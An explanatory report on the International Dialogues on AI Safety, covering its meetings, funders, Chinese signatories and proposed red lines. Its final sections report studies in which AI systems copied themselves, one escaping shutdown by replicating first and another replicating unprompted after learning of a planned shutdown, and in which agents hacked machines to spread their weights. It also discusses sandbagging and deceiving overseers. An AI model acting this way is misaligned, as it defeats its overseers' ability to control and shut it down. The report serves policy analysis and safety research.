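# Chinese scientists and the call for international AI emergency preparedness: the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and their influence on Chinese policy

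## What are the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings where senior artificial intelligence scientists and policy scholars, most of them from China and Western countries, discuss extreme risks from AI and sign joint statements on how to reduce them. The first meeting took place in England in October 2023, and the fifth in London in April 2026. The four scientists who founded the dialogues are Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

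The statements mainly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. One of the signatories' most serious worries about these systems is loss of control, when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Some experts call this implausible and others think it likely enough to take seriously, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The signatories also ask for red lines, which are things an AI system must never do or be able to do, whatever the benefit, such as copying itself autonomously.

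### Track I and Track II diplomacy

In Track I diplomacy, officials from two governments meet to negotiate an agreement, as *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* from the US Institute of Peace (USIP) explains. In Track II, experts from the two sides talk without the direct involvement of their governments. William Perry, a former US secretary of defense, described it as dialogue between non-officials that fills the gap in the official dialogue, according to *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, a page by the American foreign policy organisation NCAFP. Track II talks sometimes lead to official ones. For example, the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of Track II discussions before official negotiators took over, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

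IDAIS is a Track II dialogue. Participants in such talks speak in a personal capacity, though they may have close professional contacts with officials, as Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) explain in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for people who organise these meetings. Fynn Heide helped set up the first IDAIS meeting and now heads the organisation that runs the series, so the guide is also a fair record of what the organisers hoped for.

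A Track II statement cannot bind a state, authorize public spending or require a company to open its models to inspectors. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, gives the first statement an "enacted" date of 31 October 2023 in its entry *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)*, but the signatories only published the statement that day.

Such a statement can change what each side believes about the other. Suppose that American and Chinese decision-makers both hold back from costly safety measures because each expects the other to do nothing in return. In their guide, Guest and colleagues argue that a public account of a dialogue can weaken that expectation by letting everyone know that experts in both countries have the same worry. They also think participants can use the meetings to work out the details of a proposal and get to know the people who would later have to carry it out. These are expectations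 rather than findings, based on comparisons with earlier scientific meetings, handbooks about Track II and their own judgement. They say openly that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues.

Some later evidence suggests that unofficial talks can show where governments might agree. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) cites evidence from unofficial "Track II" talks that the United States and China could reach an initial consensus on which dangers to test AI systems for and where critical thresholds, such as red lines, might lie. However, experts who agree on a threshold have not had to weigh it against military or commercial interests, as their governments would.

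Guest and colleagues argue that scientists are suited to these dialogues because technical problems more often have a right answer that people can look for together, and because researchers who disagree about the relationship between the United States and China can set that aside while they discuss how an AI system might fail. Others put more weight on scientists' moral authority. Nathan Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an essay for Noema magazine, argues that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside can offset the ambitions of the companies. "Disinterested" is too strong, since the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Beijing statement, and a researcher at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, signed the next two.

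The organisers and their hosts see the Pugwash conferences as a precedent. Starting in 1957, these conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons, and Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Pugwash is also a warning, because it lost credibility in the United States by taking a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism.

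The guide lists other risks of dialogue. Officials may see it as an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy, and participants may damage their careers by meeting people their compatriots regard as adversaries. Conversations about safety can also spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems. Guest and colleagues also expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties on average than their American counterparts, which might limit what they could say and affect how others understood them.

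### The meeting at Ditchley Park

The four founders brought more than 20 AI scientists and governance experts to Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023. The dates come from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), of which Zhang was then dean. The guests worked in China, the United States, Canada, Britain and other European countries. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, reported in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that it organised and facilitated the event with the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group that Russell founded at Berkeley.

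The organisers call this meeting IDAIS-Oxford, and the IDAIS website dates it to 31 October, the day the statement came out. Gardels mistakenly places it at Bletchley Park, which was the site of a different event, the British government's AI Safety Summit, held on 1 and 2 November.

The two events had related purposes. The scientists released their text the day before the summit opened, and CHAI's announcement, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), mentions the summit in its opening line. At Bletchley, the attending countries agreed a declaration that recognised a shared view of AI's opportunities and risks and the need to work together on frontier AI safety, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The scientists could ask for much more because they did not represent governments.

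Their statement warned that malicious people could misuse frontier systems, that future systems might escape human control altogether, and that even systems which did what their designers wanted could destabilise existing institutions. It concluded that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. For domestic law the signatories recommended that governments:

- require registration of any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives, before anyone creates, sells or uses it;
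- monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents;
- make frontier developers submit to independent audits of their information security and the safety of their models;
- make developers hand over their risk assessments, their risk management policies and their predictions of how their systems will behave in outside evaluations and after release.

The request for predictions is the least familiar item. A regulator can compare a developer's forecast with what the system later does, and so learn how well the developer understands its product.

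Under the statement, operators must immediately shut down any system that crosses a red line, along with every copy, and governments should cooperate to create and preserve the ability to do this. Developers of the most advanced models should also show regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems will not cross the lines. Russell said in CHAI's announcement that developers who cannot show this "cannot build or deploy their systems". The Chinese version is slightly stricter than the English. Developers "should" demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction" in the English version, but in the Chinese they must prove it to obtain the regulator's approval, which reads more like a licensing requirement.

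The signatories did not say where the capability threshold should lie or what the red lines were, and they left the red lines to the next meeting, in Beijing. The shut-down rule is also hard to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. Even if copies had to be registered, a government would at best know about some of them.

The signatories asked leading AI developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

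Many of these ideas were in circulation before the Ditchley meeting. In their guide, published the same day as the statement, the organisers suggested that dialogues discuss licences for the largest training runs, safety evaluations before release, the tracking of computing clusters and the monitoring of incidents. They credited earlier papers on AI governance for much of that list. The Chinese signatories were therefore endorsing proposals already familiar to Western specialists, and not only ones the group had worked out together, though the overlap does not show who persuaded whom.

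Nineteen people signed, including two of the organisers. Four of them worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang HongJiang of the Beijing Academy of AI.

### The five meetings

Four more meetings have followed. The details below come from the IDAIS website and, for London, from announcements by Tsinghua IIIS (*Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026) and Tsinghua AIR (*Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026).

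| Meeting | Date | Place | Hosts | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | Register powerful models and shut down any that cross a red line |
| IDAIS-Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace, Beijing | Safe AI Forum, then part of FAR.AI | Agree on specific red lines for AI development |
| IDAIS-Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci, Venice | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Set up emergency preparedness agreements and institutions |
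| IDAIS-Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Require developers to give evidence of safety, and make red lines verifiable |
| IDAIS-London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society, London | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Act together to prevent AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |

For Venice, FAR.AI's own announcement gives 6 to 8 September, which fits better with its description of a three-day event.

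### How a dialogue works

Participants talk among themselves, agree on a text, and then usually present it to people with political power. In Beijing, they spent the first day discussing AI safety research agendas and possible regulation, which led to the red lines statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers wrote on the IDAIS website that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". They did not name or quote the officials, so the remark is better evidence that the officials heard the scientists' views than of what they thought of them.

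In Venice, the scientists again worked on the statement first, spending half the event on it. This time policy experts, including former heads of state, joined them for the second half, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). One of these guests, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, also signed the statement. The sessions covered early-warning thresholds (measured capability levels showing that a model may be close to a red line), government AI safety institutes, and ways for states to verify each other's claims. In Shanghai, the scientists again met senior Chinese officials, along with executives of Chinese technology companies. Tsinghua AIR's account of the London meeting describes three days of discussion and drafting and mentions no session with officials.

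Guest and colleagues had suggested fairly neutral venues, such as Singapore or Switzerland. The dialogues have instead alternated between Europe and China, and have never met in the United States. Both meetings in China ended with a session with Chinese officials, while the organisers' accounts of the first four meetings describe no equivalent session with American officials. On that record, the dialogues have had more direct access to the Chinese government than to the American one.

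Outsiders learn little about how the participants reach agreement. The guide recommended the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear at a meeting but may not reveal who said it. Consistent with this, the published accounts list topics and signatories but leave out who argued for what and which proposals were dropped. Participants also don't have to sign the statements. According to Tsinghua AIR, only some of those at Ditchley signed, so "consensus" in these statements means agreement among the signatories.

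### Who runs the series and who pays

Heide and Conor McGurk worked with FAR.AI on the Ditchley meeting and then founded the Safe AI Forum to continue the series (FAR.AI, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*). The forum started as a project inside FAR.AI, which handled its finances. By May 2025 it had become an independent non-profit, with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, on its board in a personal capacity (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025).

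The grants on public record come from Western philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, gave $500,000 for IDAIS in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In a separate round that year, the fund recommended another $580,000 of Tallinn's money for the Safe AI Forum, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended two grants to the forum totaling $1,167,513, according to its partner foundation, Good Ventures. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. These grants total about $2.7 million, though not all of it was for the meetings themselves.

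None of these grants came from a Chinese donor, although Chinese institutions co-hosted the Shanghai meeting. The organisers' guide had advised taking money only from foundations without strong links to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish line on the participating countries. These donors seem to meet that standard reasonably well. However, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy both put a lot of money into work on catastrophic risks from AI, and a reader who doubts those risks could fairly point out that the dialogues' funders already believed in them.

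## Who are the Chinese signatories, and how close are they to the government?

Twenty-five people from Chinese institutions signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements, and none is listed as a serving Chinese official. Most are scientists at universities and state-backed laboratories. A few advise the government, one is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and two work for a research body under a ministry. Fourteen signed only one statement, and six signed three or more: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang, Xue Lan and Fu Ying.

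The table lists the main signatories. BAAI is the Beijing Academy of AI, a government-backed research centre. CAICT is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

| Group | Name | Post | Signed, of the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
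| | Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| | Zeng Yi | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice |
| | Zhang HongJiang | Founding chairman, BAAI | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice |
| | Huang Tiejun | Chairman, BAAI; professor, Peking University | Beijing |
| Policy figures | Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College and head of the Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
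| | Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Company people | Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Zhipu AI | Beijing |
| | Tang Jie | Chief scientist, Zhipu AI; professor, Tsinghua | Venice |
| | Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) | Beijing |
| | Zhu Yibo | Co-founder, StepFun, an AI start-up | Shanghai |
| Staff of state research bodies | Wei Kai | Director of the AI institute, CAICT | Shanghai |
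| | Hu Naying | Senior business executive in the same institute, CAICT | Shanghai |

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also signed the London statement in April 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS. The counts below stop at Shanghai.

Some signatories may have taken up these posts after signing, because IDAIS updates people's titles on its website. The site lists Geoffrey Hinton as a Nobel laureate under the Beijing statement, which came out seven months before he won the prize. In October 2023, Tsinghua AIR described Zhang HongJiang as an adviser to BAAI.

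### Who signed and who only attended

The published lists differ in a few places. Zhang Ya-Qin is missing from the Venice list on the IDAIS website, but FAR.AI's page on IDAIS marks Zhang as a Venice signatory, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) reports that Zhang was at the meeting. The omission looks like a clerical error. FAR.AI's page also adds Dawn Song of Berkeley, and the two additions bring the Venice total from 31 to 33. For Ditchley, a footnote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, names the same 19 people as the IDAIS website.

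The organisers list Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent people at the Shanghai meeting, but not among the signatories. His laboratory co-hosted the meeting, and two of its research scientists signed. That same week Zhou gave a speech arguing that AI safety should improve along with capabilities, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the statement. The missing signature is therefore weak evidence of disagreement. A laboratory director may have more reason than a research scientist to avoid signing a text that could be read as a commitment.

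Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined the Venice discussions remotely and are listed as signatories.

### How the mix changed

| Statement | All signatories | From Chinese institutions | Scientists | Policy experts | Company people | CAICT staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, 2023 | 19 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Venice, 2024 | 33 | 12 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
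| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

These figures count people by where they work, not by citizenship. They leave out Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich who signed three of the four statements, and include Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI.

The Chinese share of signatories rose from about a fifth at Ditchley to just over half in Beijing. The Beijing list was also the broadest, including two company chief executives, ByteDance's head of research, and the telecoms investor Tian Suning. Most of the signatories from companies did not sign in Venice, and younger researchers took their places, including two from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

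Much of this follows from who hosted the meetings. BAAI was a partner in the Beijing meeting, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), and three of its leaders signed there. In Shanghai, five people from the two local hosts signed and nobody from BAAI did. US restrictions may also help explain BAAI's absence. By June 2025 the US government had put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations named on it. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest thought the listing could discourage foreign contact with BAAI, though nothing on record shows whether it did so here.

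Two of the signatories in Shanghai, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work for CAICT, which brought the list closer to the state than any earlier one. Both also hold posts in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the same ministry guides and through which Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments. Neither is a government official in the ordinary sense, but CAICT advises on policy and helps to write technical standards.

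Seven of the 25 Chinese signatories, including four of the six regulars, have posts at Tsinghua University. A statement by "Chinese scientists" therefore comes largely from one well-connected university and its partners.

### Who is missing

No one from a Chinese ministry or Communist Party body signed any of the first four statements. By contrast, Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive at Singapore's government agency for media and technology, signed the Venice statement.

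The more serious gap is among the companies, whose agreement would matter most in practice because the statements ask developers to prove that their systems are safe and to stop short of certain capabilities. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three of China's leading developers, are not on any of the four lists, and neither is Tencent. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the developer 01.AI, met the scientists on the second day in Beijing but did not sign.

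Their absence doesn't show that they are indifferent. DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed the industry alliance's commitments. Xiao Qian, a deputy director at Fu Ying's centre, sees a consensus on AI safety forming in China. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Zhipu's Tang Jie have recently spoken in public about artificial general intelligence and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. But praising safety evaluation is much easier for a company than accepting an outside limit on what it may build.

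Of the Chinese developers, Zhipu has gone furthest in supporting international AI safety efforts. Its chief executive signed the Beijing statement, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice one. *Individual Signatories*, a page of the separate Global Call for AI Red Lines, later listed Tang among that appeal's first signatories. In May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join the safety commitments that developers made at the international AI summit in Seoul.

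### Yao, Xue, Fu and Zhang

Singer and colleagues explain that academics in China often carry policy ideas to the government and advise senior leaders. Universities are also close to the party, since their presidents are generally party officials. Almost any senior Chinese professor therefore has some tie to the state, but the kind of tie varies quite a lot among the four best-known signatories.

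**Andrew Yao** has prestige more than a formal role in policy. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and President Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter. He is also the most outspoken of the four. In June 2025 he warned that large models will start to deceive people when they are intelligent enough, and urged others to take existential risks seriously, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for international limits on AI. A month later he said that artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than expected and that AI safety, unlike traditional algorithm design, has no theoretical guarantees, according to Yicai's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate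 Says*. Computer scientists can often prove that a conventional algorithm will stay within certain bounds, but nobody can yet do this for a large model. Yao was bluntest at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, where he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

**Xue Lan** has the closest working relationship with the government. Singer and colleagues call him an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms in 2021 requiring that AI always remain under human control. At the end of April 2026 he spoke at a public meeting on existential risks from AI, called by Senator Bernie Sanders on Capitol Hill. Xue proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could work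 together on safety technology, common standards and shared systems for monitoring risks, according to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), an account by Tsinghua I-AIIG, the institute he heads. He also presented China's approach to regulation, in which government and industry cooperate and adjust the rules as the technology changes, as a way to balance innovation with safety.

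MIRI's memo lists Xue among the scientists who have voiced concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but it quotes only his complaint that international agreements on AI are fragmented. His stronger warnings seem to come mostly in joint texts. In 2024, for example, he and Yao helped write an article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

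**Fu Ying** is the only one of the four to have held high government office. She is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and one of the few women to have risen that high in the ministry. Her centre at Tsinghua has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. In February 2025 she wrote an opinion article in the *South China Morning Post* on the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions. She raised concerns about current and future AI systems, and urged the leading AI powers to keep work on catastrophic risks separate from their rivalry.

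In that article she also disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, who signed the same statement and has warned that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open-source models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find and that they are safer than the closed systems of Western companies. Many of the leading developers of open models are Chinese, so her argument suits China's industry.

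**Zhang Ya-Qin** has the fewest formal ties to the government, judging by his listed posts. He was president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, before founding his institute at Tsinghua, and he is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, according to Tsinghua AIR. In 2025 and 2026 he signed the Shanghai and London statements and was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report 2025. He also sits with Yao, Xue and Zhou Bowen on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report on AI safety research. Joint texts are weaker evidence of one person's views than interviews like Yao's, but Zhang helped found the dialogues and has signed every statement, so he probably signs out of more than politeness.

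### Conviction or permission?

The signatories act as individuals, as is usual in Track II talks. The lists give each person's employer, but a signature does not commit the employer. ByteDance took on no obligation when its head of research signed in Beijing, and Zhipu bound itself only when it joined the separate Seoul commitments. The Singapore report has a disclaimer that its contributors speak "in their individual capacities" and that their views may differ from those of their organisations.

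Someone who signs in a personal capacity can still have official permission, and there is good evidence that the Chinese government was comfortable with much of what the signatories said. The 2021 ethical norms already included human control of AI. In July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI's memo. Yao gave his warning about elimination at a conference that China's premier attended, and he has since kept his posts and gained new ones. The CAICT staff took little political risk by signing in July 2025, because three months earlier the party's Politburo had held a study session on AI and called for systems of risk warning and emergency response.

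Permission doesn't explain why people chose to speak, though, or why some went well beyond the official language. Zeng Yi is the clearest example. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, although the Chinese government was promoting AI as a source of economic growth. That July he too addressed the Security Council, and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The ambassador's speech mentioned risks "beyond human control" but did not go that far. Zeng took this more alarming line even though he has ties to the state himself, as a member of a national committee that helps shape AI governance.

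Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and concluded that the experts behind CnAISDA appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, but they thought the government backed the network mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Oliver Guest, one of the three researchers, also co-wrote the organisers' guide to AI safety dialogues, so this judgement is not fully independent, but it fits the public record.

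A signatory would show more independence by pressing for something Beijing plainly opposed. Zeng's support for a pause comes closest to this, while Fu's defence of open models suggests less independence. There is strong evidence that Yao and Zeng acted from personal conviction, because they have repeated their warnings for years in their own words. The evidence is much weaker for the company and CAICT people who signed only once, since their signatures mostly show that their employers did not object.

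## Which red lines did the scientists propose, and can they be checked?

The Beijing statement proposed five red lines in March 2024. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its overseers about any of this. Testers can check for some of these abilities in a laboratory and have already found self-replication in models that anyone can download. Other lines are worded so loosely that two careful inspectors could disagree about whether a system had crossed them.

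The table paraphrases the five lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories described the list as incomplete and said they would add to it at later dialogues.

| Red line | What it rules out | Ability or action? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or create a new system at least as able as itself | Ability |
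| Power seeking | Actions that unduly increase the system's own power and influence | Action |
| Assisting weapon development | A system that makes people substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Mostly ability |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm | Ability |
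| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | Ability |

### Abilities and actions

A line on ability is stricter than a line on actions. A model that can copy itself crosses the replication line even if it always refuses to, but it crosses the power-seeking line only if it tries to seize power. The weapons line concerns how much a system helps its users, which testers can measure by comparing what people achieve with and without it.

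Regulators can check a red line on abilities by testing a model before release, when it has not yet hurt anyone, but useful work often needs the same abilities. A model that finds security flaws for a bank can usually find them for a thief, so a strict ban on that ability would also rule out the defensive tool. A negative test result also proves little, because a model that fails a task with one set of software tools may succeed with a better set. To enforce a red line on actions, regulators have to watch what a system does in simulations and in real use. Such a line lets developers build more capable systems, but the clearest evidence of a breach may come only after the damage.

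Deception is the hardest of the five to check, because a system that has crossed this line could pass the tests for the other four. Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous properties in AI systems. Deception had the largest body of evidence, but the review rated it only "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence exists but has serious limitations. Many of the experiments used artificial situations, and it was unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or repeating patterns from their training. The review adds that responsible researchers may be unable to run fully realistic tests for the most dangerous properties.

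### What would an inspector make of the wording?

"Unduly" is the weakest word in the five red lines. An AI agent given a budget to run a company's online shop might rent more servers, open new accounts and hire a contractor. Each step increases its influence, and each may be exactly what the company wanted. An inspector could not tell which steps were undue without knowing what the company had allowed. A rule against acquiring money, computing power or access without the operator's permission would be easier to enforce, because the inspector could compare the system's activity logs with its permissions. That rule would still not catch cases where the operator permits far too much.

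"Explicit human approval" is clearer, but the statement does not say who must approve, or whether one approval covers a single copy or a thousand. Companies routinely run many copies of a model to serve their customers, so an inspector would have to distinguish copies that the company started from copies that the model started. Self-improvement is even harder to check, because engineers who approve a project in which a model writes training code for its successor may not have approved each change that makes the successor more capable.

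The word "approval" also fits badly in a red line about what a system can do, because approval changes only what the system is allowed to do. The wording makes most sense as a demand for technical controls. For example, an inspector could test a lock that stops a model from starting a copy until a person releases it.

The signatories also did not say, in the other lines, how large a financial loss is "serious", how much extra help with weapons is "substantial", or how often a system must mislead people to do so "consistently". They seem to have known the lines were imprecise, since they called for methods to put them into practice before there was a real risk of a system crossing them. The loose wording probably made it easier for 24 people from several countries to sign.

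### How would governments enforce the lines?

The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, but did not set the thresholds. The Ditchley statement had asked only for models to be registered. Registering training runs would let a government know about a powerful system before it exists. The signatories also wanted registration to give governments the means to stop a dangerous model from spreading or operating.

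The scientists' main tool for getting countries to comply was access to global markets, which a country would gain only by passing an international audit. Each country's regulators would adopt requirements that match a global standard, and the auditors would check those national rules rather than individual models.

The signatories wrote that this would effectively prevent anyone from developing or deploying a system that crosses the lines. That seems too optimistic. A company can train a model and use it internally without selling anything abroad, and people can download an open-weight model from another country without a sale. The threat also works only if the countries with the largest markets are willing to shut out a major supplier. They would find it hardest to shut out the United States or China, whose developers matter most.

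As at Ditchley, developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines. The Beijing signatories suggested rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, though developers of large models would have to rely mostly on tests. Six months later in Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* repeated that developers must show their national authorities that their systems will not cross the lines.

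The signatories also repeated the Ditchley request that at least one third of AI research and development budgets go to safety. One speaker who also wanted clear red lines suggested a much lower share, 10%, at a forum that Concordia AI held at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Either figure would be hard to audit without a definition of safety research, because a company could count ordinary work on product reliability.

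### Have AI systems crossed the line on self-replication?

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems had crossed the replication line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes their tests of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. They connected each model to software that let it plan, run commands on a computer and read the results. They then told it to make a running copy of itself on the same machine, and left it to work without human help. They counted a trial as a success only if a separate, working copy of the whole system was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of its ten trials and Llama in five, and neither model ever refused.

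The failures show how limited these systems were. In three trials, Llama never found a way to replicate. In another failed trial, a system identified a possible conflict between programs and shut down the one running its own model.

The study tested only two models, with ten trials each. The models already had all the files they needed, so the trials did not test whether they could break into another computer, pay for one or avoid detection. The researchers also reported that a system could escape a shutdown by copying itself first, but they had added code instructing it to do so. This shows that a person can build such a system, not that the model had a goal of surviving. The researchers' warning that AI systems might form a species and collude against humans goes far beyond the results.

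People have also objected that the researchers told the models to replicate. This matters less for a red line on the ability to replicate, since a model that can copy itself on command has that ability. Pan and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI and Google gave similar instructions in their own tests, and that a malicious person could trigger replication in many ways. Pan later signed the Shanghai statement.

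The Fudan group then tested 32 systems in a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), and found that 11 could replicate. One of these used a model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% for a model of that size to 70% for one with 123 billion parameters. In a separate scenario, a system copied itself without being instructed to, after it learned during another task that people planned to shut it down.

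The significance of such results depends on the definition of replication. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, counts copying a local file, although it describes copying to another machine as much more complex and relevant to risk. Eight models succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task. A regulator who used the easier definition would find breaches in many systems, including some that pose little danger.

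By 2026, models could do the harder version, which was to break into a computer, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, did this with its own weights in 33% of the trials in which it did not refuse. In a separate run, the same model copied itself across four machines on three continents in under three hours, with no human intervention after the initial instruction.

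The same tests show how quickly the ability is growing. Closed models had to copy a Qwen model instead of themselves, because the companies keep the weights private. Excluding refusals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% in about seven months.

These were easy targets. The researchers built them with a single weakness and no defences, and told the agents where to find them. In the real world, an agent would also have to find a vulnerable computer powerful enough to run it. Air and colleagues tested whether models can replicate, not whether they are inclined to. They note that the British government's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the success rate it measured rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

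The review by Uuk and colleagues came out in October 2026 but covers only models released up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the second Fudan study conflicted with a British set of tests of the component skills. The 2026 results largely settle whether models are able to replicate autonomously, at least for poorly defended computers.

Several models that anyone can download, including the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, have crossed the line if crossing it means being able to finish the job without human help. This reading is more sensible than counting a researcher's order as "explicit human approval", under which most of these successes would not cross the line. A criminal could give the same order, and a line that allowed this would not protect anyone.

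### Did Anthropic's models cross the line on cyberattacks?

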